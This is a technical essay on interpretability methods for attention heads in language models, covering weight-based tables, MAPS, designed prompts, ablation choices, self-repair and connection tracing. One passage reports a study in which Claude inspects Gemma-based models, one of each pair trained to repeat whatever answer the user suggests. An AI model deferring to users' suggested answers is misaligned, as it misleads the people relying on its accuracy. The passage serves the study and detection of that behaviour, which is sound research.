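Wang and colleagues ran a test like step 4 on their name mover heads, but they took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP, so their result leaves out whatever the layers between that MLP and the name movers added. Step 4 includes those additions because it starts from the vector the head reads, but it covers only the texts in the sample.

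One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was first noticed on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer so that the model can repeat it. When Luger and colleagues looked at ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. They broke the attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, as they had for the rhyming head. Across several kinds of text, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce that content. Almost any token can be relevant, so a list of tokens would not have revealed this rule. Their best guess is that the head has a single role, but they say their description is still too vague to test on every example.

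The OV table has the opposite weakness, because it multiplies the head's output by the unembedding as if that output went straight to the logits. This assumption suits name movers in layers 9 and 10 better than an early head such as L3H0, whose positional information is useful only to later heads. For early heads, one can leave out the token matrices and examine OV itself. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in OV. Such heads may be deleting information that earlier components wrote.

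### MAPS: searching every head for known functions

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) apply the OV table to whole models. Their method, MAPS, starts from lists of word pairs that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score for a relation is the fraction of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k outputs that the head raises most when it attends to s. For GPT-2, k is 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. They count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. To find heads that suppress a relation, they look at the outputs a head lowers most. As in the L1H5 table, they usually pass the embeddings through the first MLP before the head.

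They tested 20 relations on six models. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed the threshold for at least one relation. When they replaced every head's OV matrix with a random one of similar scale, only five passed. The threshold therefore excludes most chance matches, though a head that passes it may still fail on 85% of the pairs.

To see whether the scores match what heads do when the model runs, Elhelo and Geva used prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded each head's output at the last token. They then calculated the same score from the recorded outputs and correlated it with the score from the weights. They did this once with each head restricted to attending to the last token and once with normal attention. These are some of the correlations for GPT-2 XL:

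| Relation | Attending only to the word itself | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Name copying | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Copying any word | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The first column shows that the OV table predicts well what a head writes if it attends to the word. The drop in the second column is unsurprising, because MAPS does not use the QK circuit and heads often attend elsewhere. In Llama-3.1 8B, a newer model, name copying stays at 0.95 in both conditions. Elhelo and Geva also switched off the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-2 XL, removing 38 heads that scored highly for mapping countries to capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 88% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 86%. This supports using the scores to find a group of heads, but it doesn't show what any one of the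 38 contributes.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS correctly labels all three name movers as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. It also finds 21 more name copiers, six of which Wang and colleagues had already identified as backup name movers. (The figure of 21 comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 25 previously unrecognised heads with similar functions.) The extra heads may copy names on other tasks. All five known heads also pass the threshold for many other relations, so these labels describe only part of what their weights can do.

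Testing a head against a list of relations can reveal only the relations on that list. As an alternative, Elhelo and Geva pick the 30 tokens whose embeddings keep most of their length, or grow most, when multiplied by OV. They list the five outputs each token raises most and ask GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. For example, one head mapped a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In a comparison with human judges, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. It found patterns for 60% to 96% of heads in middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in early layers and the last ones. The lower rate in early layers is consistent with the problem that early heads' output mostly isn't in the form of words.

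For a head with large incoming query or key weights, MAPS can therefore suggest what the head writes, but not where earlier heads cause it to attend.

### Prompts that change one thing

Designed prompts can test both where a head attends and how it affects the logits, but the hypothesis has to predict something that a rival explanation would not. Suppose the claim is that L9H9 attends to the name that has occurred only once and raises its logit, while a rival explanation is that it attends to whichever name came first. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" cannot distinguish them, because "Mary" fits both descriptions. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the two explanations predict different results. If the claim is right, the head's attention at "to" should move to "John", and its direct contribution to the logits should now favour "John" over "Mary".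 If the rival is right, neither should change. Replacing the second "John" with "Anna" gives another comparison, in which no name is repeated.

Both versions of the prompt should have the same number of tokens, because an extra token shifts every later position. The word under test should not come first, because the first token attracts attention whatever it is. Elhelo and Geva put their words into short sentences for this reason. The experimenter then varies the names, their order and the rest of the sentence, and writes down what will count as a success before running anything. Successes in attention and in output should be counted separately, because a head can attend where predicted but lower the logit it was supposed to raise.

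The number of successes is hard to interpret without the number of trials and the success rate expected by chance. A head that chose between two names at random would be right half the time. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 86%.

It's worth trying the whole range of values when the changed word can take many. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to track line widths but also links the two tokens of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". Neither the attention patterns nor the breakdown of scores suggested any exceptions between 1000 and 1999. But when Luger and colleagues put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

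### A head for place names

Luger and colleagues used designed prompts most fully on another head in the same model. Its strongest attention was mostly between places, with some people and teams. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for, which counts against the obvious guess that it links things that belong together. They wrote a few sentences to explore this. In these, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

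The new hypothesis was that the head attends to the item that does not belong. The test used 185 generated sentences. Each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, compared with 20% expected by chance, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head could produce this result by raising attention to foreign cities or by lowering attention to the country's own. To find out which, the researchers recorded the head's query vector for each country in "The country X" and its key vector for each city in "The city X is well known". They subtracted the average query over all countries from each query, and the average key over all cities from each key, to remove what all countries or all cities share. They then took the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing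 the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. The head therefore lowers attention to the country's own cities, which leaves more for the foreign one because the attention weights must sum to 1. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive similarity, +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

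On ordinary text the rule was much less clear. Some of the strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved places all in one region. One puzzling case was the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. The largest contribution to the score paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key at "a". If the mismatch between the two countries mattered, replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia should remove the attention, and the weight on "a" did fall from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. With the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27, so most of them also attend to "a", but far less than Ivory Coast does. Something besides the mismatch must contribute to the original 0.87.

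Luger and colleagues still had to explain how information about Zambia had reached the word "a". The only earlier token connected with the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They ranked the model's heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambia features that the place-name head reads. This is K-composition, which they found by working backwards from one unexplained attention weight. They inferred the connection from attention and weights, but did not block it to see whether the later head changed. They describe the place-name head as only partly understood, and their experiments concern where it attends, not what it writes.

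### Language models as readers of weights

Choosing prompts and reading tables takes time, and language models can now do some of this work. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small models that predict text one character at a time, each with four layers of six heads. One was trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Kundu removed the embeddings and the unembedding, so Claude could not build token tables. It could calculate anything from the remaining matrices but could not run the models. Kundu asked it to name each model's training language, induction heads and previous-token heads, but not to describe every head.

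Kundu then ran the complete models on repeated random characters to see which heads had these patterns. Each model had one induction head above the threshold of 0.3, and Claude's list included it in all 15 runs. Every head it named had a higher induction score than every head it left out. But the lists were often too long and included heads that scored between 0.03 and 0.19. The average F1 score, which is 1 only when a list contains every correct head and no others, was 0.70 for induction heads and 0.78 for previous-token heads. Claude always missed the Python model's strongest previous-token head, L2H0, because it had concluded that such heads must be in layer 0. It answered "English" for the training language every time.

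Its method was essentially the one Elhage and colleagues introduced. It multiplied out QK and OV circuits, examined their eigenvalues and compared composition scores with those of random matrices. This suggests that a language model can carry out a known analysis and recognise a well-documented role, but there is less reason to expect it to recognise one that no one has described. The 15 runs also cover only three models, and repeated runs on the same model often gave the same answer.

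Another of Kundu's experiments compares reading weights with testing prompts. It used three pairs of models based on Google's Gemma 3 270M. In each pair, one model had learned to answer questions correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Given only the weights, Claude picked the model that repeats suggestions in all six runs and named a head as responsible in each. Kundu checked these heads on 200 new prompts. A head passed if its attention to the suggested answer was at least 0.10 higher than in the other model of the pair, and at least twice as high. None of the six passed. When Claude could also run its own prompts and see the attention patterns, all six heads it named passed, and it needed only two to four calls per run to test prompts. The check was a somewhat poor test of the first six heads, since Claude had chosen them for what they write and the check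 measured only where they attend. Kundu did not ablate them to find out whether they mattered.

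## Ablating the head and measuring what is lost

A head can attend where a hypothesis predicts and still make no difference to the model's answers, perhaps because another head does the same job. Ablation tests directly whether the head makes a difference, by comparing a normal run of the model with one in which the head's output is replaced. The result depends heavily on the replacement and the metric, and later components often make up for part of the loss.

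### What to put in the head's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can harm the model. It deletes information the head took from the input, which is the effect one wants to measure. It can also insert wrong information, which they call spoofing. Later components may then treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

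Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros to test what happens when the head writes nothing. But a head's output usually has a constant part that later layers rely on, and zeroing removes it along with the part that depends on the input. Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that zeroing can also considerably change the length of the residual stream vector, which changes the number that layer normalisation divides by.

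Replacing the head's output with its mean over a dataset keeps the constant part, so this ablation tests whether the model needs the output to vary with the input. The mean may be a vector that the head never writes, since the average of two very different outputs can resemble neither. The result also depends on the dataset. If a head writes a signal that a name comes next at the end of every IOI sentence, a mean over IOI sentences preserves at least part of that signal, while a mean over web text removes most of it.

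One can also take a separate mean at each position, over prompts built from the same template. This tests whether the output at a position such as the final "to" needs to differ between prompts. It preserves anything that depends only on the position or the template, so it can miss a head that marks the end of the sentence. A mean pooled over all positions has the opposite problem, because if a head normally writes only at the last token, the pooled mean weakens its signal there and adds a faint version everywhere else. In ordinary text, a given position holds a different kind of word in each passage, so per-position means preserve little besides the effect of position itself.

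Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its real output on another, randomly chosen prompt (the donor), to test what happens if the head responds to the wrong text. The head does produce this vector, but the vector carries information from the donor. For example, a name mover's output from a sentence about Anna will raise the logit of "Anna". Results also vary with the choice of donor. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 donors and still found substantial variation between them. Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict between the donor's information and the original prompt by using a matched prompt, such as the same IOI sentence with other names. It cannot detect anything the head does equally on both prompts, and a suitable match may be hard to construct for ordinary text.

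Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the constant vector a* that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M(x with the head's output set to a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the model's prediction on input x and L is the loss between the two predictions. The ablation measures how well the model could do without any information from this head about the particular input. No other input-independent replacement can give a lower loss. Resample ablation, for instance, amounts to trying many constants and averaging their losses, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant.

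There is no formula for a*, so one searches for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps with batches of 20 examples, and stops early if the loss on held-out examples has not improved for 150 steps. The constant is specific to the task, and it can make the ablated model look better than it is. For example, if one answer is right 90% of the time, a constant that favours that answer recovers much of the performance.

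Li and Janson compared the methods on every head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences:

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Value from a random prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

By their reasoning, any loss above the optimal loss is spoofing, because the best constant carries no more information about the input than zero or the mean does. For a typical component, about nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation and about two thirds of the harm from mean ablation would therefore be an artefact. Zero ablation also ranks components in a noticeably different order from the counterfactual method.

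Papers use the same names for different operations, so it helps to check the formula. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), "mean-ablate" means making the head attend equally to every position so far, so that it writes an average of the text. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) also changes the attention scores, not the output, by setting them to their mean. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), "random ablation" replaces a head's output with another head's.

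### A head with a constant output

Suppose a small model chooses between answers A and B. Head h writes 4 on every prompt. Head g writes 1 when the answer is A and −1 when it is B. A later neuron adds the two numbers and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The logit of A minus the logit of B equals 2 × (the neuron's output − 4).

| | Correct minus wrong logit, A prompts | Correct minus wrong logit, B prompts |
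|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 2 |
| h set to zero | −6 | 8 |
| h set to its mean | 2 | 2 |
| g set to its mean | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the model answer B every time, so h looks vital. Mean ablation replaces h's output of 4 with its mean, which is also 4, so nothing changes and h looks idle. Both results are correct. The model needs the 4, just as it might need a bias term, but h carries no information about the prompt. If h wrote 4 only at the last of eight positions and 0 at the others, its pooled mean would be 0.5, and inserting that would again make the model answer B every time. Inserting the mean for the last position alone would change nothing there.

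Real heads can come close to this. A head that attends mostly to the first token writes nearly the same vector at most positions, and GPT-2's value biases add a constant to every head's output. If zero ablation has a large effect but mean ablation has none, this suggests that the head's contribution is constant rather than dependent on the text.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put different replacements on one scale. They take two matched prompts with opposite answers. If a unit has the value a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing a with v gives the dose

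λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the head at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the head its value on the partner prompt. If a head writes 5 on A prompts and 3 on B prompts, setting its output to zero gives a dose of −4 on an A prompt and +4 on a B prompt. Both push the model towards B four times as strongly as the head ever does. Setting the output to the mean, 4, gives a dose of 0 on both prompts. In real data, even the mean is neutral only on average, because a pair with a small difference between its two values can receive a large dose.

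### What to measure

The broadest measure is the rise in average loss over a large sample of text. It requires no hypothesis about what the head does, but it can hide a rare function. If a head matters at one token in 200 and its removal raises the loss there by 0.8, the average rises by only 0.004. A head whose removal raises the loss by 0.004 at every token would have the same score. Decreases in loss at some tokens can also cancel increases at others.

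Rushing and Nanda found that heads have a significant direct influence on only a small share of tokens, so they scored each head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. This suits a survey of many heads, but it favours cases where the head happened to do well. To test a claim about what a head does, it's better to choose the tokens where the claim says the head should matter, before seeing any results. For an induction head, these would be the tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the passage. Also reporting the loss on the remaining tokens shows whether the damage from ablation is concentrated where the claim predicts.

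The logit difference between two answers is even more specific. It cancels anything that changes both logits equally, which makes it useful for studying how the model chooses between two names. But if an ablation lowers both names' logits by 3, the difference stays the same, even though the model may now predict "the" instead of a name.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how GPT-2 small's whole output distribution changes when they ablate a backup name mover on IOI sentences. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect lay along the direction that separates IO from S, which is the only part the logit difference measures. It would therefore be useful to measure the change in the full distribution as well.

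### Direct and total effect

A head's direct effect on a logit is what its output adds through the unembedding, with the divisor in layer normalisation held at its normal value. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the head is ablated, including the effects of any resulting changes in later components. A head whose output is used mainly by other heads can have a small direct effect and a large total effect.

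A head's direct effect on a prediction is zero when the head writes only at other positions, because the logits at each position depend directly only on what components write there. On IOI sentences, the duplicate token and induction heads act at the second mention of the subject, so their output there can affect the prediction after "to" only if another head carries it forward.

Gong and colleagues' ablations of GPT-2 small show how far direct and total effects can differ. On their prompts, which use a single template, the logit of IO exceeds that of S by 2.57 on average. The three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to this difference, yet removing all three lowers it by only 0.28. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.31, and removing the induction heads lowers it by 1.34. Ranking these groups by total effect alone would make the name movers look least important, even though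 they write the answer.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar difference between early and late layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Ablating an early attention layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, whereas the effect of ablating the last layers was almost entirely direct.

One can split the total effect further by holding attention patterns fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) records all the patterns in a normal run and reuses them while ablating a head. Later heads can then receive different values but cannot attend to different places. If an ablation does much less damage with the patterns fixed, the head probably matters because it directs later heads' attention. In that paper's models, ablations with and without fixed patterns gave similar results. Identifying which later head is affected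 requires path patching.

### How other components compensate

The name movers' small total effect is the best-known example of self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation. Wang and colleagues discovered it when they removed the name movers and found other heads, the backup name movers, taking over. Gong and colleagues measured each group's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal:

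| | Normal | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads 1.17, so about half of the recovery came from heads other than the backups. These other heads include the negative name movers, which normally lower the logits of names and do so less when the name movers are ablated. The label "backup" is slightly misleading, since the backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda note that the backups sometimes act as ordinary name movers on other text.

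McGrath and colleagues tested whether self-repair occurs outside this task. They gave their model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer, and MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected might cause self-repair.

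Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect that was removed, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that self-repair does not seem to occur for early previous-token and induction heads.

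Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation alone. Let S be the final normalisation's divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. If nothing else responds, the change in the correct logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, which makes the divisor S′ smaller than S and amplifies everything that remains. If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

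It is unclear how much of self-repair normalisation explains. Rushing and Nanda give a rough figure of around 30%, described in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed, the backup name movers kept 81% of the growth in their importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response in their experiments to normalisation. The three figures measure different quantities in different models, but all of them leave most of the compensation to be explained by heads and MLPs.

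Another mechanism is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found that a few neurons in the last MLP often account for much of the repair, but these neurons differ from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

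Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation generally occurs because the later component was already opposing the earlier one, and ablation reduces that opposition. They tested this on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that classified statements as true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that strongly influenced the classification, varied the strength of those neurons' signal, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the answer. If a unit acts as a reserve that switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those rose as the earlier signal weakened. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same roughly linear change, all in the compensating direction.

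Gong and colleagues' measurements fit Ahmad and colleagues' account better than Gong and colleagues' own description of the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. As Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the average harm from also removing one backup rose almost exactly linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Rushing and Nanda's results on ordinary text vary too much to settle the question there. Ahmad and colleagues could explain some of that variation by the different doses that an ablation gives on different prompts, but they have tested only these two tasks.

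### Detecting compensation

For a head that writes at the position of the prediction, a total effect well below the direct effect is a warning sign. Ablating heads together can then identify what compensates. If removing one head costs 0.2, removing another costs 0.1 and removing both costs 1.5, the extra 1.2 shows that each was covering for the other. Testing all pairs is expensive, so Gong and colleagues start from the heads they already suspect of being compensated:

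1. Ablate each other head on its own and measure the change in the model's output distribution.
2. Remove the suspect heads, then ablate each other head again and measure the further change.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

With the three name movers as suspects, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The top eight heads included four of the eight known backups, and the top twenty included six. Ranking by ordinary single ablation put the backup higher only 60% of the time. Damage to the model does not by itself explain the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at a similar depth, and when they removed these sets, the backup ranked higher about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The method is less convincing across twelve other test cases, where its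 scores agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Freezing provides that independent measure. After ablating a head, one fixes a later head's output at its value from the normal run, so that it cannot respond to the ablation. Any further loss is the amount by which the later head was compensating. Freezing the eight backups after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, but freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method, none of them known backups, lowered it by 1.36. A large loss from freezing therefore shows that the later heads' response matters, but not that they have taken over the ablated head's function. Freezing only the normalisation divisors removes their part of the compensation, and freezing every later component leaves only the direct effect of the ablation.

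### Control heads and error bars

Removing almost any head changes something, so an ablation effect means little without a comparison. The comparison heads should come from the same layer, because the typical effect can differ greatly between layers. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a study of a transformer with four layers of four heads, zeroing any head in layer 0 partway through training raised the loss by 1.0 to 1.7, while zeroing a head in layer 1 raised it by 0.10 to 0.14. Every layer 0 head would therefore look unusually important if it were compared with heads from the whole model.

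Gong and colleagues' controls on IOI sentences show the same need for care. Removing three random heads from anywhere in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 0.15 on average, while removing three other heads from the name movers' own layers lowered it by 0.09. The 0.28 effect of removing the name movers looks less impressive when compared with the control from the same layers.

Small models have few same-layer controls. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so even if the effects were in random order, a given head would have a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of showing the largest effect in its layer. Comparing a single head with the rest of its layer therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level. A better test combines several high-weight heads from different layers, comparing each with the other heads in its own layer. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* takes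 controls from one layer first, then from other layers if the number of heads to ablate exceeds the layer's size. The controls are then only partly matched for depth.

Randomly chosen control heads may also have the role under test. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* avoids this by excluding the 300 heads with the highest induction scores. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so a study of it could exclude far fewer. To test a claim about incoming connections, the most relevant controls are heads in the same layer with low incoming composition weights. They should also write vectors of similar length to those of the head being tested, because ablating a head that writes longer vectors can do more damage regardless of what it reads.

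Comparing a ranking of heads with a rival ranking is a stricter test than comparing it with random selection. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes both comparisons in Qwen3-8B, a larger model, using questions that share little wording with the passage containing the answer. The intact model scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct answers. Ablating the paper's top 50 heads reduced the score to zero, while ablating random heads never took it below 0.358. Ablating the top 50 heads from two versions of an older method reduced it to 0.292 and 0.337. The choice of heads therefore matters, and the new ranking improves on the older ones.

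The uncertainty estimate should be based on variation between prompts. For each prompt, one can subtract the ablated result from the normal one, and then calculate a confidence interval for the mean difference. If the mean drop is 0.28 and the differences have a standard deviation of 1, then 96 prompts give a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.48. Tokens in one passage are not independent, so treating each as a separate observation makes the interval too narrow. Treating prompts from one template as independent causes the same problem when the claim is about sentences in general. With resample ablation, one should also average over several donors for each prompt. These steps don't account for variation between models, a limitation Gong and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests.

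### Whether incoming weight predicts the effect of ablation

No published study appears to test directly whether heads with high incoming composition weight have larger ablation effects. The closest evidence comes from Ahmad and colleagues. For each later unit, they measured how well the weights it reads with align with the vector that the important earlier neuron writes, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Depending on the model, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how strongly the unit responded to changes in the earlier signal. It also correlated at 0.68 to 0.86 with the unit's own effect on the answer in the intact model.

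These correlations are encouraging but concern a narrower question. Ahmad and colleagues started from one or two neurons they already knew to be important, and they selected the later units because those units write words related to truth or falsehood. Incoming weight covers connections from all earlier heads, including many that may be irrelevant to the task. A strong connection can also be unimportant on a particular task, as Merullo and colleagues found for the connection from L8H3 to L9H9.

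A direct test would not be difficult in GPT-2 small. It would involve calculating the incoming query, key and value weights of the 132 heads in layers 1 to 11, ablating each head, and correlating the weights with the ablation effects within each layer. Comparing heads across layers would be misleading, because a head in layer 11 can receive from 132 earlier heads and a head in layer 1 from only 12, and ablation effects also change with depth. The test should use both ordinary text and tasks where particular heads are known to act, since a head with large incoming weights may have a role that doesn't show up in an average over all tokens. With 132 heads, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.17, small enough to detect a relationship as strong as the one Ahmad and colleagues report.

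## Testing whether the incoming connection produces the role

Ablating a head can show that the model depends on it, but not that the head depends on the incoming connection it was selected for. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads from 132 earlier heads as well as the embeddings and the earlier MLPs, and its role may come from any of them. To test whether one connection matters, a researcher can measure the signal it carries on real text, then change only that signal.

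### Why a large weight may carry nothing useful

A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated features overlap. For example, three unit vectors spread evenly around a circle have pairwise dot products of −0.5. If a component reads along one of them, it also picks up a signal along either of the others at −0.5 times its strength, whether or not that helps the model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for them in a small transformer they trained at Anthropic.

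The model has one layer with four heads and an MLP, and its residual stream has 256 numbers. Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with 4,096 more interpretable features and multiplied out the matrices. This gave about 331 million weights connecting tokens, positions, features and logits. They used two measures of what a weight does:

- Effectiveness estimates how far removing the weight would shift the model's output distribution, for better or worse. For a weight w into the logit of token j, it is ½w² times the average of s² p_j (1 − p_j), where s is the strength of the input and p_j is the probability of j.
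- Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. A negative value means the weight does harm.

The largest weight from the token "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths lower the logit of "utions" whenever "IN" occurs. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which raise the logits of plausible capital-letter continuations such as "T" and "E".

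Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the cross-entropy loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights in order of size raised the loss far more, so size was generally a poor guide to importance. But one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful.

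Large connections can also cancel each other out. A feature that responds to line breaks had its largest positive weights from token positions, but position information also reached it through the attention heads, and the two contributions added up to a roughly constant amount. Neither connection helps explain when the feature is active, although the large weights from token positions suggest that it depends on position.

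None of these weights connects one head to another, because a one-layer model has no later heads. Interference in connections between heads is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, since heads also pass signals through a stream too narrow to keep them all separate. Even two randomly oriented matrices would have a composition score of about 1/√768, or 0.036, in GPT-2 small. But the 70% figure does not apply to connections between heads. Each connection combines thousands of interactions between directions, and a useful one may be among them even if most are interference.

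### Measuring what passes through the connection

To measure what an earlier head a passes to a later head b on a given text, rather than what the weights would allow it to pass, one can multiply head a's actual output by head b's matrices. The formulas for the three kinds of composition still apply, with head a's measured output u in place of OV_a x_k. Head a adds x_iᵀ QK_b u_j through the keys, and u_iᵀ QK_b x_j through the queries, to the score that head b at position i gives position j. Through the values, head a adds the sum over j of A_b(i,j) OV_b u_j to head b's output at position i.

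*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) measures the strength of a key connection by the standard deviation of its contributions over positions, because only differences between scores affect attention. If head a raises head b's scores for four positions by 3 each, the strength is 0 and head b's attention stays the same. If head a raises one of those scores by 4 and leaves the other three unchanged, the strength is about 1.7.

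They checked this measure against ablation in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they added up the strengths of its connections to all later heads over 1,000 sentences. They then subtracted the component's output from what the later attention layers read, left the MLPs' input unchanged, and measured how much worse the model predicted other text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between total connection strength and the drop in prediction quality averaged between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the model. A similar test of connections to MLPs gave correlations of 0.86 to 0.96.

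These correlations are high, but they provide limited evidence about any single connection. Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer, chosen to span the range of strengths, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. They also summed all of a component's outgoing connections, and a component with strong connections overall may still have one that is strong but useless.

Chen and colleagues' method for tracing individual connections is called UNPACK. It needs only one run of the model per prompt. Starting from a chosen head with a certain amount of credit, it works backwards:

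1. It divides the credit among the positions the head attended to, according to how much each contributed to the head's output.
2. It divides each position's share equally among the queries, keys and values.
3. For each of these three branches, it divides the credit among the earlier components according to what they contributed.
4. It repeats the procedure for those components until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

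Contributions can be negative, so shares would become very large where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. UNPACK prevents this by limiting how small the total in the denominator can be.

Chen and colleagues used UNPACK on 100 IOI prompts to rank the heads in layers 1 and above that feed each class of later heads. The table gives the median rank of the top head in each earlier class, followed by how often any head of that class appeared. Bold marks the connections that Wang and colleagues had established by intervention.

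| Later heads and branch | S-inhibition | Induction | Duplicate token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, queries | **1 (100%)** | 4 (63%) | 18 (5%) | 10 (56%) |
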